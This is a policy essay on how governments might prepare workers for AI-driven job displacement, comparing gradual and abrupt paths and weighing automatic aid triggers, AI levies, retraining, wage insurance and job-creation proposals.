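OpenAI releases a series of increasingly capable models instead of developing a very powerful one in private and releasing it at the end. It calls this "iterative deployment" and defends it partly by arguing that it gives people time to adapt. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that people learn what AI can do by using it, and that mistakes do less harm while the models are weak. He also argued that gradual releases let governments write rules and the economy adjust before stronger models arrive.

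This works only if people can learn from one model before the next replaces it. The newest model in the survey by Mertens and colleagues was eleven months old when their paper appeared in July 2026. In those eleven months, the length of tasks AI could complete had grown about eightfold by METR's measure. The survey gave readers detailed information about a model that few people still used.

Gradual release can also reduce the time workers and institutions have to adapt, even though it is meant to give them more. Customers pay for each model, and that money helps developers build the next one sooner. Companies also keep some models private, so the public can't learn from them.

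Even when people have time to learn, gradual change may not alarm anyone enough to act. When change is gradual, many of the people who lose out are graduates who have never had a steady job. American law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but no employer has to announce that it will leave posts empty. These graduates usually can't claim unemployment insurance either.

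Another problem is that AI may improve at many kinds of work at once. Mertens and colleagues think governments still have several years to prepare, but warn that steady progress across many tasks leaves few kinds of work unaffected. Telephone operators displaced by AT&T's switches could become typists because the switches didn't automate typing. A displaced bookkeeper who retrains as a paralegal may find that, by the time they finish, AI can also do legal research.

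Public experience with AI has still prompted some efforts to help workers adapt. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US started in June with four states and more than $500 million to spend on training and on ways to keep people in work. A former Democratic commerce secretary and a former Republican governor founded it, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Brookings, a research institute, describes other state proposals, such as a "right to retraining". These efforts would probably not have appeared in 2026 if AI companies had kept their models private.

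The consultancy McKinsey estimates that about 11 million American workers may have to change occupation over the next decade. For that many people, $500 million is still a tiny sum, about $45 each. So far, iterative deployment has helped people notice the problem more than solve it.

### Aid that starts automatically

A government can decide in advance to provide aid if unemployment or output passes a set level. The aid then starts without a new law, and politicians can't hold it back to win votes on other issues. Nobody has to prove that AI caused a particular job loss. An ordinary recession would also trigger the aid, but people who lose their jobs in a recession need help too.

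In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to households when unemployment, averaged over three months, rises half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. An existing American programme also uses rising unemployment as a trigger, in its case to lengthen unemployment benefits. In states that use the programme's broader trigger, unemployment must be at least 6.5% and at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the two previous years.

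Both triggers suit a recession, when unemployment rises quickly. If AI instead raised unemployment by 0.2 points a year, Sahm's payments would never start. The longer benefits would not start either, because when unemployment reached 6.5%, it would have risen only 7% from 6.1% two years earlier. If unemployment rose by a full point each year, both would start.

A trigger for a gradual path should therefore depend on the level of unemployment, or compare it with a fixed year such as 2019. It could also use the share of recent graduates who have jobs, since unemployment statistics don't count young people who stay at university or stop looking because they can't find work.

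In the abrupt case of Proposition 5 in Imas and colleagues' paper, wages fall before anyone loses a job, so a trigger based on unemployment would react too late. One based on wages in each occupation would react sooner, but it would give more false alarms because wages fall for many reasons.

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of their profits above a set share of world output. At a 1% share, the promise would take effect when a company's annual profits passed about $1.2 trillion, more than ten times the current combined annual sales of OpenAI and Anthropic. The clause would raise a lot of money if one company captured most of AI's value in a jump, but it might raise none if the same value arrived gradually and competition led companies to pass it on to customers.

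A levy that grows with AI use would start earlier. The closest precedent is a fund in the American trade law of 1974 that was supposed to grow with imports, but the government never set it up. A 1% levy on the two companies' sales would raise about $1.1 billion a year now, and $5.4 billion if their sales grew fivefold again. However, AI companies would probably pass part of the levy on to their customers.

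Protection against hacking and other misuse could still come too late if its funding depends on AI's economic gains. If Jones is right that weak links delay AI's benefits more than its dangers, governments may have to pay for this protection before AI has made them much richer.

### Which measures suit which path

Retraining takes time, so it suits a gradual path best. McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of 6 to 16 million workers, depending partly on how quickly firms adopt AI and other automation.

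Eleven million people over ten years would be 1.1 million a year, more than eight times as many as trade aid covered in the mid-2000s. Ramírez and colleagues think only about one in seven of the 11 million could move with little or no retraining, and about 85% of growing jobs require a certificate or other credential.

Good training can pay off. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications for trade aid went to lenient officials with workers whose applications went to strict ones. According to Equitable Growth, he estimated that retrained workers gave up about $10,000 in income during their courses and earned $50,000 more over ten years. If the gain came evenly, workers would need two years to make up the lost income. In a fast takeoff, AI might take over their new jobs before then.

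Wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone accepts a lower-paid job, works faster. The American version covered workers over 50 and paid up to $10,000. Hyman and two colleagues compared people just above and below the age cutoff. Eligibility made people 8–17% more likely to be employed during the first two years and raised their earnings by $18,000 over four years. The extra tax they paid more than covered the cost. But wage insurance helps only if there are other jobs to take, so it would do little after a jump that removed most office work at once.

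On a gradual path, young people need help getting a first job more than existing workers need protection from dismissal. A government could pay part of a beginner's wage, which would also preserve the routine work through which people learn to supervise AI. Irwin and Brown describe a larger proposal from Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. He prefers this to cash payments because workers can demand better wages when employers compete for them. His plan could work as long as people do these jobs better than machines, but a government would need years to hire and train millions of carers and teachers.

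After a jump, people would need money within weeks. Cash payments and longer unemployment benefits can arrive that quickly if the government already has the records and payment systems, and nobody has to predict which occupations will survive. If AI could do nearly all work, these payments might have to become permanent. A levy to fund them would be easier to collect if it were agreed beforehand than if lawmakers had to negotiate it with companies that had just become very rich.

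Some preparations are useful whether AI advances slowly or quickly. Equitable Growth recommends giving aid automatically to anyone who loses a job in a high-risk occupation, with a legal limit on how long officials can take to approve it. Better general unemployment insurance would help people whatever the cause of their job loss. Health insurance that doesn't depend on an employer would make a layoff less dangerous and make it easier to leave a declining profession early. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of AI is no excuse for delaying such help. There may be no time to build the programmes after a fast change, and if the change is slow, the government will have spent some money early on people who were out of work anyway.
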